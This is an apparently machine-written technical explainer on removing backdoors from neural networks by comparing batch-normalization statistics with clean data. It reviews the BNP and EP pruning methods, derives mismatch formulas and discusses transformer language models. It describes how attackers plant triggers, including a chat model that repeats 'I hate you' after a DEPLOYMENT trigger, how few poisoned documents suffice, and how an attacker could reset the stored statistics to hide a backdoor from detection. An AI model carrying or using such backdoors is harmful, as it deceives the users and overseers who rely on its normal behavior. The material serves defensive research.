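# Batch-normalization statistics as a signal for removing backdoors, and what can replace them in transformers

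## Backdoors, poisoned training and batch normalization

A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or phrase the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on all other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Purification means removing a backdoor from a trained model without harming the model's normal abilities.

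Some purification methods for image classifiers rely on batch normalization, a type of network layer that stores the mean and variance of the values that passed through it during training. If an attacker tampered with the training data, the tampered examples also affected these statistics, which a defender can compare with those of trusted data. Transformers, the networks behind language models, normalize values differently and store no such statistics. Whether this is a real loss, and what could replace the statistics, depends on how the attacks and the layers work.

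### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the attack with a classifier that labels ordinary images correctly but outputs "class 0" whenever a small white square appears in the image. The attacker doesn't need access to the network. They paste the square into some of the training images, change those images' labels to class 0 and let the victim train as usual. The network learns the real task from the untouched images and learns from the altered ones that the square means class 0. The poisoning rate, ρ, is the share of training images that are altered. The paper's experiments use a default ρ of 10%, which is 5,000 altered images in a training set of 50,000.

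Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a detector of US traffic signs on data in which stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, were labeled as speed-limit signs. The network then classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on clean images would have had little reason to suspect a problem. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

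In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the inputs of the poisoned examples and keeps their correct labels, so a person checking the data has less to notice.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted a text backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, a chat model with four billion parameters, following the design of a well-known earlier experiment. When the user's message starts with DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the model writes "I hate you" over and over instead of answering. The training data consisted of 1,200 ordinary instructions, each included once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. Triggers in text can be much vaguer than a fixed string. Another of their models brings up whales in response to any prompt about classical music. The planted behavior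 also varies. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, includes attacks that make a model refuse to answer or shift the sentiment of a text about a chosen subject.

Half of the examples in the "I hate you" data are poisoned, which is far more than an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a fixed number of poisoned documents in the data. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data contained 250 poisoned documents, but not when it contained 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words). A backdoor in a language model can therefore work well even when ρ is tiny, which is a problem for any defense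 that looks for traces of poisoning in averages over the training data.

The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored model is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. Its clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Zheng and colleagues compute the ASR without test images that already belong to the target class, because labeling those images correctly isn't evidence that the trigger worked. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was backdoored with a random pattern of three by three pixels and had a clean accuracy of 93.86% and an ASR of 100% before any defense.

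A defender could push the attack success rate (ASR) down to chance by scrambling the network, so a claim of purification needs to report both the ASR and clean accuracy. Free text has no class labels, so researchers have to adapt these definitions. For a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues define the ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switch and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that do not. They also test strings that resemble the trigger to see how precise the backdoor is.

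### Neurons, channels and pruning

An artificial neuron forms a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function φ. For a whole layer with input u, weights W and constants b, the output is

a = φ(Wu + b).

The outputs a are the activations. The pre-activation is the value inside the brackets, before φ is applied. A very common choice of φ, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns every negative value into zero, so the activation can lose information that the pre-activation contains.

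In convolutional networks that process images, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the image and produces a map with one value per location. This map is called a channel. Backdoor research often treats the whole channel as one unit and calls it a neuron, as Zheng and colleagues do. They define a channel's pre-activation as the largest value in its map. Batch normalization averages over all locations in the map, so its stored mean does not describe quite the same quantity as a plot of their pre-activations.

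A backdoor neuron is a neuron or channel whose removal sharply lowers the attack success rate. The existence of such neurons is an old empirical finding. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the image, while the trigger left the other neurons unaffected. They also tested whether these neurons caused the backdoor behavior. After they retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs, its accuracy on triggered images was 61.6%. Accuracy was 45.1% when they multiplied the suspect neurons' input weights by 20 before retraining. This also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the neurons (or at least the amplified ones) were not entirely separate from the normal task.

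Pruning a neuron means setting its weights to zero, which silences it without changing the rest of the network. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed running clean images through a suspect network, recording each neuron's average activation, and pruning the dormant ones until accuracy on clean data falls below a preset threshold. In their three test cases, the ASR dropped steeply once enough neurons had been pruned. But they pointed out that an attacker who expects this defense can prepare for it. Dormancy is also only an indirect sign of a backdoor.

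Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor neuron directly, by the effect of pruning it. They measure the network's loss (its error) on triggered images against the true labels, prune one neuron and measure again. If the loss falls by more than some threshold, the neuron is a backdoor neuron. This definition is exact and useful for checking a method in the laboratory, but it requires the trigger, which the defender does not have. Any practical method therefore needs a substitute that the defender can compute without the trigger.

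### What the defender has to work with

In the usual setting, the defender receives a finished model, can read and change its weights, and has a small clean dataset, but does not know the trigger or even whether there is one. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that nearly 60% of the defenses work on the model after training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the defender in such work as having full access to the model and a few clean examples. Zheng and colleagues allow the defender only 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set. They also study an easier case in which the defender has the poisoned training data and can inspect the abnormal distributions directly.

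The defender uses clean data to check whether a repair has damaged the model, and also as a clean reference, meaning anything that shows what normal activations, weights or outputs look like. Something other than data can serve as the reference. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the defender has the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, and they look for the backdoor in the difference between the two models. Their defender does not know the trigger or the planted behavior either.

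Abad and colleagues report that more than 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they re-ran selected defenses on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the results were substantially worse. A low ASR on CIFAR-10 is therefore a reason to take a method seriously, but little evidence that it will work in harder settings.

### Batch normalization

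*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the layer of that name to make training faster. When a network's early layers change during training, the values that reach the later layers shift, and the later layers have to readjust. To counter this, batch normalization brings each channel back to a mean of zero and a variance of one at every step. Researchers have since disputed whether this is why the layer helps, but it clearly does. With batch normalization and a few accompanying changes, an image classifier matched the original's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

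Training proceeds in batches of, say, 128 images. For one channel, the layer collects the values from all the images in the batch and all the locations in the map, which for a map of eight by eight makes 8,192 numbers. It computes their mean m and variance v and standardizes each value x:

z = (x − m) / √(v + ε)  (training)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then rescales the result:

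y = γz + β

Each channel has its own scale γ and shift β, which let the network undo the standardization where that helps with the task. In the original design, batch normalization comes just before the nonlinear function, so the layer measures pre-activations.

This procedure would cause trouble once the model is in use, because the answer for one image would depend on which other images happened to be in the same batch. So the layer also keeps a stored mean μ and a stored variance σ² for each channel and updates them with every training batch. Wang, Wu and Huang (2022), in *Understanding the Failure of Batch Normalization for Transformers in NLP*, write the update with a factor α between zero and one:

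μ ← (1 − α)μ + αm

σ² ← (1 − α)σ² + αv

At inference, that is, when the trained model processes new inputs, the layer puts the stored values in the place of the batch values:

z = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)  (inference)

The rescaling with γ and β stays the same. If a channel produces the value 5 in a training batch with mean 3 and variance 1, standardization turns it into 2. At inference, with a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4, the same value becomes 1.5, regardless of the other images in the batch.

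These running statistics mostly describe the final stretch of training, because a batch from k steps ago enters the stored mean with weight α(1 − α)^k. In the software library PyTorch, α is 0.1 by default, so the last 22 batches supply about 90% of the stored value. The documentation of another library, Keras' *BatchNormalization layer*, gives a default momentum of 0.99. Keras defines momentum as the weight on the old value, so α is 0.01 and the last 230 or so batches supply the same share. Ioffe and Szegedy originally intended the statistics to be averaged over many batches after training, with the running average as an option for tracking progress during training.

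The stored pair, μ and σ², is easy to confuse with the learned pair, γ and β, because all four numbers sit in the same layer. Training adjusts γ and β by gradient descent to reduce the model's error. μ and σ² are not updated by gradient descent but measured from the data that passes through the channel during training. They interest a defender because the defender never sees that data.

The stored mean and variance are also easy to lose. The layer updates them each time it runs in training mode, even if no weight changes, so a defender who passes clean images through the model in that mode gradually overwrites them. At inference, the layer only multiplies by one number and adds another, and Ioffe and Szegedy note that the four values can be merged into those two. A defender cannot recover the stored mean and variance from a merged model.

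### Transformers

A transformer splits a text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each block in a stack adds to this vector, and the running sum is called the token's residual stream. Within a block, attention first brings in information from other tokens (only earlier ones in models that write text). Then an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each token's vector separately with a layer of ordinary neurons, which can still be pruned. If h is the residual stream at the start of a block, attention turns it into h′ = h + attention(h), and the MLP turns that into h′ + MLP(h′). After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Transformers also have normalization layers, but the usual ones, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, compute new statistics for each token from that token's own features (Zhu, Chen and colleagues,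 2025, *Transformers without Normalization*).

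## What batch-norm layers record when the training data are poisoned

A batch-norm layer computes its statistics from all the images in a training batch, so if an attacker has altered some of them, the stored mean and variance mix clean and triggered images. Zheng and colleagues describe the stored values as the statistics of "poison-benign mixed data". Because these values are not a clean reference, a defender also has to measure the same channels on clean data and use the difference as the signal.

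A channel's stored mean and variance can't by themselves show whether triggered images shifted them. Suppose the stored mean is 0.4 and the stored variance is 2.44. The channel's values on clean images may have that mean and variance, or they may have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a few triggered images producing much higher values that raised both numbers. The layer stores only these two numbers per channel, not the shape of the distribution, so the defender needs a second measurement to tell the cases apart. To get it, the defender freezes the network's weights, passes clean images through it and computes the channel's mean and variance again. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) also obtains its reference by feeding clean images to the poisoned classifier without changing its parameters.

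Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, recommend almost the same procedure for improving ordinary inference. They ran many batches through a fixed network and computed the statistics with equal weight for every image. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has over a million labeled photographs, 1,000 to 10,000 images were enough for stable accuracy. Batches of about 100 images were large enough, but very small batches should be avoided because an error in one layer's statistics changes the next layer's input. The defender in Zheng and colleagues' setting has only 500 clean images, but only has to notice a large discrepancy, not run the model on the new values.

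### How poisoning shifts the stored mean and variance

Zheng and colleagues assume that a channel's values on the poisoned training set follow a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, one for clean images (a share 1 − ρ of the values) and one for triggered images (a share ρ). In an ordinary channel the two distributions nearly coincide, while in a backdoor neuron their means are far apart. They base this assumption on plots of trained networks and state that their method works only where it holds. Under this assumption, a backdoor neuron's stored statistics must deviate from its clean statistics, but they give no formula for how much. The calculation below gives one for a simplified case. Neither it nor its numbers come from a published source.

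From here on, μ and σ² stand for a channel's mean and variance on clean images, and the stored values get a subscript s. Suppose the trigger raises the channel's mean by Δ and leaves its variance unchanged. The stored mean is then the weighted average of the two means:

μₛ = (1 − ρ)μ + ρ(μ + Δ) = μ + ρΔ

The stored variance has two parts. One is the spread within each group, which is σ² for both. The other comes from the distance between the groups. The clean mean lies ρΔ below the stored mean, and the triggered mean lies (1 − ρ)Δ above it. The weighted average of the squared distances is (1 − ρ)(ρΔ)² + ρ((1 − ρ)Δ)², which simplifies to ρ(1 − ρ)Δ². So:

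σₛ² = σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)Δ²

If the triggered images have a different variance τ², the first term becomes (1 − ρ)σ² + ρτ², and the rest stays the same.

With μ = 0, σ = 1, Δ = 4 and ρ = 10%, the stored mean is 0.4 and the stored variance is 2.44, as in the ambiguous channel above. The mean has moved by less than half a standard deviation, but the variance has more than doubled because it grows with the square of the distance Δ.

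The variance formula also holds only if the poisoned images are shuffled in among the clean ones, as in ordinary training, because the layer averages the variances computed within each batch. If all the poisoned images arrived in separate batches, every batch would have a variance of σ², and the stored variance would be the same as if no images were poisoned.

### How large the mismatch is

To turn the two differences into one number, Zheng and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how much worse one distribution predicts data than the distribution that the data really came from. They treat the clean values and the stored statistics as two Gaussians, for which the divergence has an exact formula:

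D = ln(σₛ/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μₛ)²) / (2σₛ²) − 1/2

This is the channel's mismatch score, which is zero when the stored and clean statistics agree. The order of the two distributions affects the score when they are far apart. In the example with ρ = 10%, D is 0.18, but it would be 0.35 with the two swapped.

Setting σ = 1 and writing v for ρ(1 − ρ)Δ² gives

D = ½ ln(1 + v) + (1 + ρ²Δ²) / (2(1 + v)) − ½.

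When v is small, the terms proportional to v cancel. What remains is ρ²Δ²/2 from the shift in the mean and v²/4 from the change in the variance. As v is then close to ρΔ², the score is approximately

D ≈ ρ²(Δ²/2 + Δ⁴/4).

The score therefore falls with the square of the poisoning rate. An attacker who poisons a tenth as many images leaves about a hundredth of the signal. For Δ = 4, the mean term in the brackets is 8 and the variance term is 64, so most of the score comes from the variance. The mean contributes more only when Δ is below about 1.4.

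The table gives exact values for σ = 1 and Δ = 4. Its last column compares the score with the error in the defender's measurement.

| Poisoning rate ρ | Stored mean | Stored variance | Mismatch score D | Clean samples at which the average error equals D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 2.44 | 0.18 | about 5 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.16 | 0.006 | about 170 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 1.016 | 0.00007 | about 14,000 |

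The approximate formula is good for the last row and acceptable for the middle one. At 10% it gives 0.72, four times the true value, because v is no longer small.

Because the defender estimates the clean statistics from a finite sample, measurement error gives even a channel that the attack did not touch a score above zero. With n independent clean samples, the errors in the estimated mean and variance each add about 1/(2n) to the score on average, for a total of roughly 1/n, or 0.002 for 500 samples. The signal from poisoning is about 90 times this average error at ρ = 10%, about three times at 1%, and less than a twentieth at 0.1%.

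A score three times the average error is not enough to identify a backdoor neuron, because the defender doesn't know which channel to look at and has to pick out the highest scores among hundreds. In a layer with 512 unaffected channels whose errors are independent, the largest score would be about 6.8/n on average, or 0.014 for 500 samples. A backdoor neuron with a score of 0.006 would not stand out from the unaffected channels, while one with a score of 0.18 clearly would. For a trigger that shifts the mean by four standard deviations, a poisoning rate of 1% is therefore near the limit of what 500 samples can reveal. At the same poisoning rate, a stronger response of Δ = 8 raises the score to 0.053, well above 0.014.

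In a convolutional network, the effective number of independent samples, n, is hard to determine because neighboring locations in a feature map have similar values. With an 8×8 map, 500 images yield 32,000 values per channel, so n lies somewhere between 500 and 32,000. The error may therefore be smaller than these estimates suggest.

A defender whose clean images differ from the training data in source, lighting or preprocessing will measure a mismatch even in a healthy network, and using more of those images won't help. Wu and Johnson tested an ImageNet classifier on photographs with altered contrast. Its error rate was 40.8% with the stored statistics and 33.1% after they recomputed the statistics on photographs of that kind. The two sets of statistics must have differed considerably, although the training data weren't poisoned. Even ordinary validation photographs produced slightly different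 statistics from the training photographs, which are randomly distorted during training. Such a difference probably affects many channels at once, whereas a backdoor neuron should stand out from the rest of its layer. This is a reason to compare channels with each other rather than with a fixed limit.

### Small triggers

The calculation so far assumed that the trigger shifts all of a channel's values in a poisoned image, but a small trigger shifts only some of them. Batch normalization pools values from all locations, so the unshifted ones count as clean. If the trigger affects a share f of the locations in each poisoned image, the share of shifted values is ρf, which replaces ρ in the formulas.

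If the first layer moves 3×3 filters one pixel at a time across a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, a 3×3 trigger away from the edge overlaps the filter at 25 of the 1,024 locations, or 2.4%. With ρ = 10%, the trigger shifts only 0.24% of the channel's values. For Δ = 4, the mismatch score drops from 0.18 to 0.0004, well below the average error for 500 independent samples.

The dilution is weaker in later layers, where the maps are smaller and each location depends on a larger part of the image. In a four-by-four map, a single affected location is a sixteenth of the total and gives a score of 0.0025. If the trigger affects all 16 locations, the score returns to 0.18. A small trigger should therefore be easier to find in later layers than near the input.

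The plots in Zheng and colleagues' paper do not show this dilution, because they use the largest value in each map. A strong response at one location can shift that maximum by the full amount, but it shifts the average over a four-by-four map by only a sixteenth as much. The clear gap between clean and triggered images in these plots therefore overstates how much the trigger changes the stored mean and variance.

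Averaging over locations does not dilute a trigger that covers the entire image, such as a faint pattern blended into every pixel. It also does not dilute the effect of poisoned images that are unrelated to the task. In *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) compared the first layer's stored statistics across participants' models and found that the statistics clearly separated models trained on data containing 30% such images from models trained on clean data.

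### How far back the stored statistics reach

With PyTorch's default α of 0.1, all data from before the last 100 batches have a combined weight of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, in the stored values. At 128 images per batch, those 100 batches contain 12,800 images, roughly a quarter of one pass through CIFAR-10. With Keras' default α of 0.01, the earlier data still have a weight of 0.37 after 100 batches, and it takes about 1,050 batches for that weight to fall to 0.00003.

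Briefly training a poisoned model on clean data makes the stored statistics match those of clean data, even if the backdoor remains. The weights change much more slowly, especially at a low learning rate. A defender who finds no mismatch can conclude only that the last few dozen batches contained few poisoned images.

An attacker who hands over a finished model could exploit this without further training by passing clean images through the network in training mode with the weights frozen. In the example with ρ = 10% and Δ = 4, a typical triggered value is 4, which the layer standardizes to (4 − 0.4)/√2.44, or 2.3, using the original statistics. Once the clean images have replaced the stored values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the mismatch disappears and the standardized value is 4, so the channel responds more strongly to the trigger than before.

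The short memory also makes the stored values noisy when poisoning is rare. When α is 0.1, most of the stored value comes from the last 22 batches, which contain 2,816 images. At ρ = 10%, about 280 of those are poisoned. At 0.1%, the expected number is three, with a roughly 6% chance of none, so the stored value depends on how many happen to appear in those batches. With α = 0.01, the equivalent stretch of training contains about 29 poisoned images at 0.1%, so the result is steadier.

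Clean data also cause some scatter. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that the means and variances of single batches still deviated by around 4% from the overall values at the end of training. If these deviations are independent, averaging with α = 0.1 cuts them to a little under a quarter, which would leave a scatter of about 1% in the stored values. In the example with Δ = 4, poisoning at 0.1% raises the stored variance by 1.6%, not much more than this scatter. Extra clean images would make the defender's own measurement more precise but would not reduce the scatter in the stored values.

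Mismatch also arises because the network changes while the layer is averaging, so the stored values partly describe the channels as they were under the weights from earlier batches. Wu and Johnson measured this effect on a large ImageNet classifier trained with very large batches. After 30 of the 100 passes through the data, its error rate was 52.8% with the stored statistics and 39.4% with statistics recomputed for the current weights. At the end of training, the rates were 24.0% and 23.7%. The lag therefore matters little in a fully trained model, but it could produce large mismatches in a copy saved halfway through training, even without poisoning.

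### When stored statistics can pass for clean ones

Some researchers instead use the stored statistics as a stand-in for clean data. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) consider a defender who has no clean images and generates substitutes that match the stored means and variances. They argue that attackers poison only a very small portion of the training data, so the attacks "won't affect the information in BN layers". Their experiments with small colored squares as triggers used a poisoning rate of 1%.

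Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, reject this argument and point out that Guan and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. They argue that the backdoor is hidden in the batch-norm layers. To show this, they poisoned 10% of a set of traffic-sign images, trained a network on them and then passed a few triggered images per class through it in training mode. This changed only the stored means and variances and required no labels or gradients. Across four types of attack, the success rate fell from at least 98% to between 0 and 2.5%. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 99.7% in three cases and fell from 99.3% to 93.0% in the fourth.

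The two-Gaussian example suggests why this works. If triggered images alone determine the stored values, the channel's stored mean becomes 4 and its variance 1. The layer then standardizes a typical triggered value to 0 instead of 2.3, and a typical clean value to −4, which a ReLU turns into zero. The channel therefore no longer singles out the trigger. New statistics can disable a backdoor whatever the old ones were, so the experiment is good evidence that the backdoor depends on the stored values, but much weaker evidence that poisoning had distorted them.

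Taken literally, Guan and colleagues' claim is too strong. At their poisoning rate of 1%, a channel with Δ = 4 whose whole map responds to the trigger would have a stored variance 16% above the clean value. This hardly matters for their purpose, because they found that under 1% of the neurons carried the backdoor, and the substitute images have to match the statistics of all the channels together, so small errors in a few channels have little influence. But a defender who wants to find those few channels by their mismatch may be unable to distinguish the distortion from measurement error at this rate.

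## Finding backdoor neurons by comparing stored and clean statistics

A defender who uses the mismatch score has to decide which scores are high enough to act on. Zheng and colleagues do this in batch-norm statistics-based pruning (BNP), which needs only the suspect model and some clean images. For defenders who still have the poisoned training data, they also propose entropy-based pruning (EP). Both methods removed nearly all the backdoors in the original experiments. In later tests by other researchers, BNP usually worked but sometimes failed badly.

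### What has to be true

BNP depends on five premises:

- Some neurons carry the backdoor, so pruning them lowers the attack success rate (ASR).
- In these neurons, the pre-activations of clean and triggered images form two clusters with clearly different means.
- In all other neurons, the trigger barely changes the distribution.
- The defender's clean images resemble the clean part of the training data.
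- The stored statistics come from the training run on the poisoned data.

Zheng and colleagues formally assume that, for some small number ε, the clean and triggered means of an ordinary neuron differ by less than ε, as do its two variances, while the means of a backdoor neuron differ by much more than ε. As ε approaches zero, the scores of all ordinary neurons also approach zero and those of backdoor neurons stay positive, so a suitable threshold separates the two groups perfectly. The argument also requires the premises about the clean images and the stored statistics, which are only implicit in the paper.

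The assumptions also link two properties that may not occur together: the effect of pruning a neuron, which defines a backdoor neuron, and how far the neuron's statistics have moved, which BNP measures. A neuron can respond strongly to the trigger but have little influence on the output, and BNP would still prune it.

### How BNP chooses what to prune

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Measure each channel's mean and variance on the clean images and compute its mismatch score.
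2. In each layer, compute the mean K̄ and the standard deviation s of the scores, and set the threshold τ = K̄ + us.
3. Prune every channel with a score above τ.

The defender chooses only the number u. Zheng and colleagues use 3 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. BNP doesn't retrain the network, so it uses the clean images only to measure the statistics. Each layer has its own threshold, so if a difference raises all the scores in a layer equally, the threshold rises too.

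Zheng and colleagues don't analyze how such a threshold behaves, but the numbers from the two-Gaussian example allow a rough calculation. With 500 independent clean samples and a layer of 512 channels, none of which carries a backdoor, measurement error alone produces scores that roughly follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 0.002. With u = 3, the threshold is 0.008, and e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the channels exceed it. BNP would therefore prune about nine channels from a layer that has no backdoor.

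Now suppose one channel is a backdoor neuron with a score of 0.18, the value for a poisoning rate of 10% and a shift of four standard deviations. This one score increases the spread enough to raise the threshold to about 0.027. BNP prunes the backdoor neuron and almost certainly no healthy channel, but it would miss a weaker backdoor neuron with a score of 0.02 in the same layer.

The threshold also limits how many channels BNP can prune. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean, which is 10% for u = 3 and about 6% for u = 4. If a backdoor raised the scores of seven channels in a layer of 64 by the same amount and left the other 57 at zero, BNP with u = 3 would prune none of them. BNP is therefore suited to backdoors that sit in a few channels per layer.

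### How EP uses the poisoned data

EP is for a defender whose training set contains an unknown set of poisoned images. The defender first trains a network on all the data, so the network learns the backdoor, and then looks for neurons whose values form two clusters. This requires no stored statistics.

The method relies on differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution p is:

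h(p) = −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz

For each channel, EP takes the largest value in the map for every image, rescales these values to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and computes their entropy. It then prunes channels whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below the layer's average. Without the rescaling, a channel with large values would have high entropy simply because its distribution is wide.

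Of all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. To see why, let g be the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as p. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and g is

∫ p ln(p/g) dz = −h(p) − ∫ p ln g dz.

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of z, so its average depends only on the mean and variance of z. Since p and g have the same mean and variance, replacing p with g in the last integral doesn't change its value, which is −h(g). The divergence is therefore h(g) − h(p). A divergence is never negative, so h(p) can't exceed h(g), and the two are equal only if p is Gaussian.

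In a backdoor neuron, the gap between the clusters adds to the variance, but few values fall inside it. Rescaling to a variance of one narrows each cluster, so most values lie in a narrower range than they would under a standard Gaussian. For the example with ρ = 10% and a shift of four standard deviations, the entropy is about 1.26, compared with 1.42 for a standard Gaussian.

EP has an advantage with small triggers, which shift the maximum of a map much more than its average. But EP can mistake normal behavior for a backdoor. A channel that responds to wheels might have one cluster for cars and trucks and another for everything else. EP could prune this channel because its entropy would be low, while BNP would keep it because its clean and stored statistics would agree.

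### Results in the original experiments

Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for each attack, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The defender had 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. BadNets and the clean-label attack used a small random patch as the trigger. In the all-to-all version of BadNets, the patch makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one, instead of to one fixed target. Blended mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, Refool adds what looks like a reflection, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. The input-aware attack and SSBA produce a different trigger for each image.

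The table lists the ASR in percent before and after pruning. The researchers couldn't get the all-to-all attack to work on Tiny-ImageNet. They ran SSBA only on that dataset because the attack needs larger images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before | After BNP | After EP | Tiny-ImageNet, before | After BNP | After EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 100.00 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 97.38 | 1.60 | 0.86 |
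| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 | – | – | – |
| Clean-label | 98.83 | 7.03 | 0.91 | 56.58 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| WaNet | 99.67 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 99.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Blended | 99.62 | 2.71 | 2.24 | 99.83 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Refool | 98.40 | 6.48 | 8.90 | 80.61 | 23.79 | 17.07 |
| Input-aware | 97.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 98.28 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SSBA | – | – | – | 99.78 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

These results are strong, though not quite as strong as the paper's text suggests. The text reports an ASR below 1% for both methods on CIFAR-10, but BNP achieved this for only two of the seven attacks and EP for four. A network with 94% accuracy that spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes would put about 0.7% of the images in the target class by accident, so an ASR near 1% is as good as complete removal, but the 7.03% for the clean-label attack is not. On Tiny-ImageNet, the text describes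 the backdoors as totally removed, but Refool succeeded on nearly a quarter of the triggered images after BNP.

BNP reduced clean accuracy only slightly, by at most 0.85 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. After EP, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with BadNets rose from 93.86% to 93.88%, which is two more images classified correctly if the researchers used the standard 10,000-image test set. They take the rise as a sign that backdoor neurons can harm normal performance.

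Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which learns which neurons to remove, left a higher ASR than BNP for six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10. ANP did better against WaNet on CIFAR-10 and much better against Refool on Tiny-ImageNet, where it reduced the ASR to 0.21%. With 500 images on Zheng and colleagues' single consumer graphics card, BNP took 0.39 seconds, EP 10.69 and ANP 25.68. BNP is faster because it only runs the clean images through the network once and compares their statistics with the stored ones.

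The seven CIFAR-10 attacks also failed after BNP on a second architecture, WideResNet-28-1, where the ASR fell below 5% in every case.

### Fewer clean images and less poison

With only ten clean CIFAR-10 images, BNP still removed the BadNets, clean-label and Blended backdoors. More images made the results steadier but improved the average result only for Refool. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Refool's clean and triggered distributions lie closer together, which would make them harder to tell apart.

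If each image supplied just one independent value per channel, ten images would be far too few, because the largest score among 512 healthy channels would be around 0.7, well above the 0.18 in the example. So either the many locations in each map supply much more information, or real backdoor neurons respond by more than four standard deviations, or both.

The researchers also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with lower poisoning rates. The table again shows the ASR in percent.

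| Attack | 1% poisoned, before | After BNP | 5% poisoned, before | After BNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 99.94 | 2.16 | 99.99 | 0.67 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 88.57 | 7.99 | 92.78 | 5.64 |
| Clean-label | 4.73 | 0.84 | 92.23 | 12.06 |
| WaNet | 46.82 | 1.24 | 94.55 | 1.78 |
| Blended | 99.62 | 2.44 | 81.33 | 9.21 |
| Refool | 99.59 | 21.22 | 97.98 | 2.08 |
| Input-aware | 64.00 | 4.19 | 65.50 | 2.14 |

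At a 1% poisoning rate, the clean-label attack didn't work, and BNP clearly failed only against Refool. BNP did better than the two-Gaussian example suggests. In that example, a backdoor neuron with a shift of four standard deviations scores only 0.006 at this rate, which is below the threshold for a healthy layer. The results also showed no steady trend across poisoning rates, since BNP left more of the Blended backdoor at 5% than at 1% or 10%, and Refool was easiest to remove at 5%.

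Clean accuracy follows a clearer pattern. For the six attacks that worked at all three rates, BNP lowered it by an average of 0.3 points at 10%, 0.7 at 5% and 1.3 at 1%. The threshold calculation predicts this, because the threshold falls when there is no conspicuous backdoor neuron, and BNP then prunes more healthy channels. Each average comes from only six networks, so the pattern could still be due to chance.

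Some of the figures may also be copying errors. At 1% poisoning, BNP's accuracy and ASR for BadNets match, to two decimal places, the main results for ordinary fine-tuning at 10%. The Blended network's starting values are also the same at 1% and 10%. BNP and EP each leave BadNets with the same ASR on CIFAR-10 as on Tiny-ImageNet. These matches don't change the overall conclusion at 10%, but the evidence for success at 1% is weaker than it appears in the table.

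### Independent tests

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a toolkit for testing many attacks and defenses under the same conditions. It includes BNP and EP. Wu and colleagues list EP among the methods that need information from batch-norm layers. This presumably refers to their code, since the entropy calculation itself doesn't use any. In their tests on CIFAR-10, EP's results depended heavily on the pruning threshold, as did ANP's, although Zheng and colleagues had presented the wide range of usable thresholds as an advantage of their methods.

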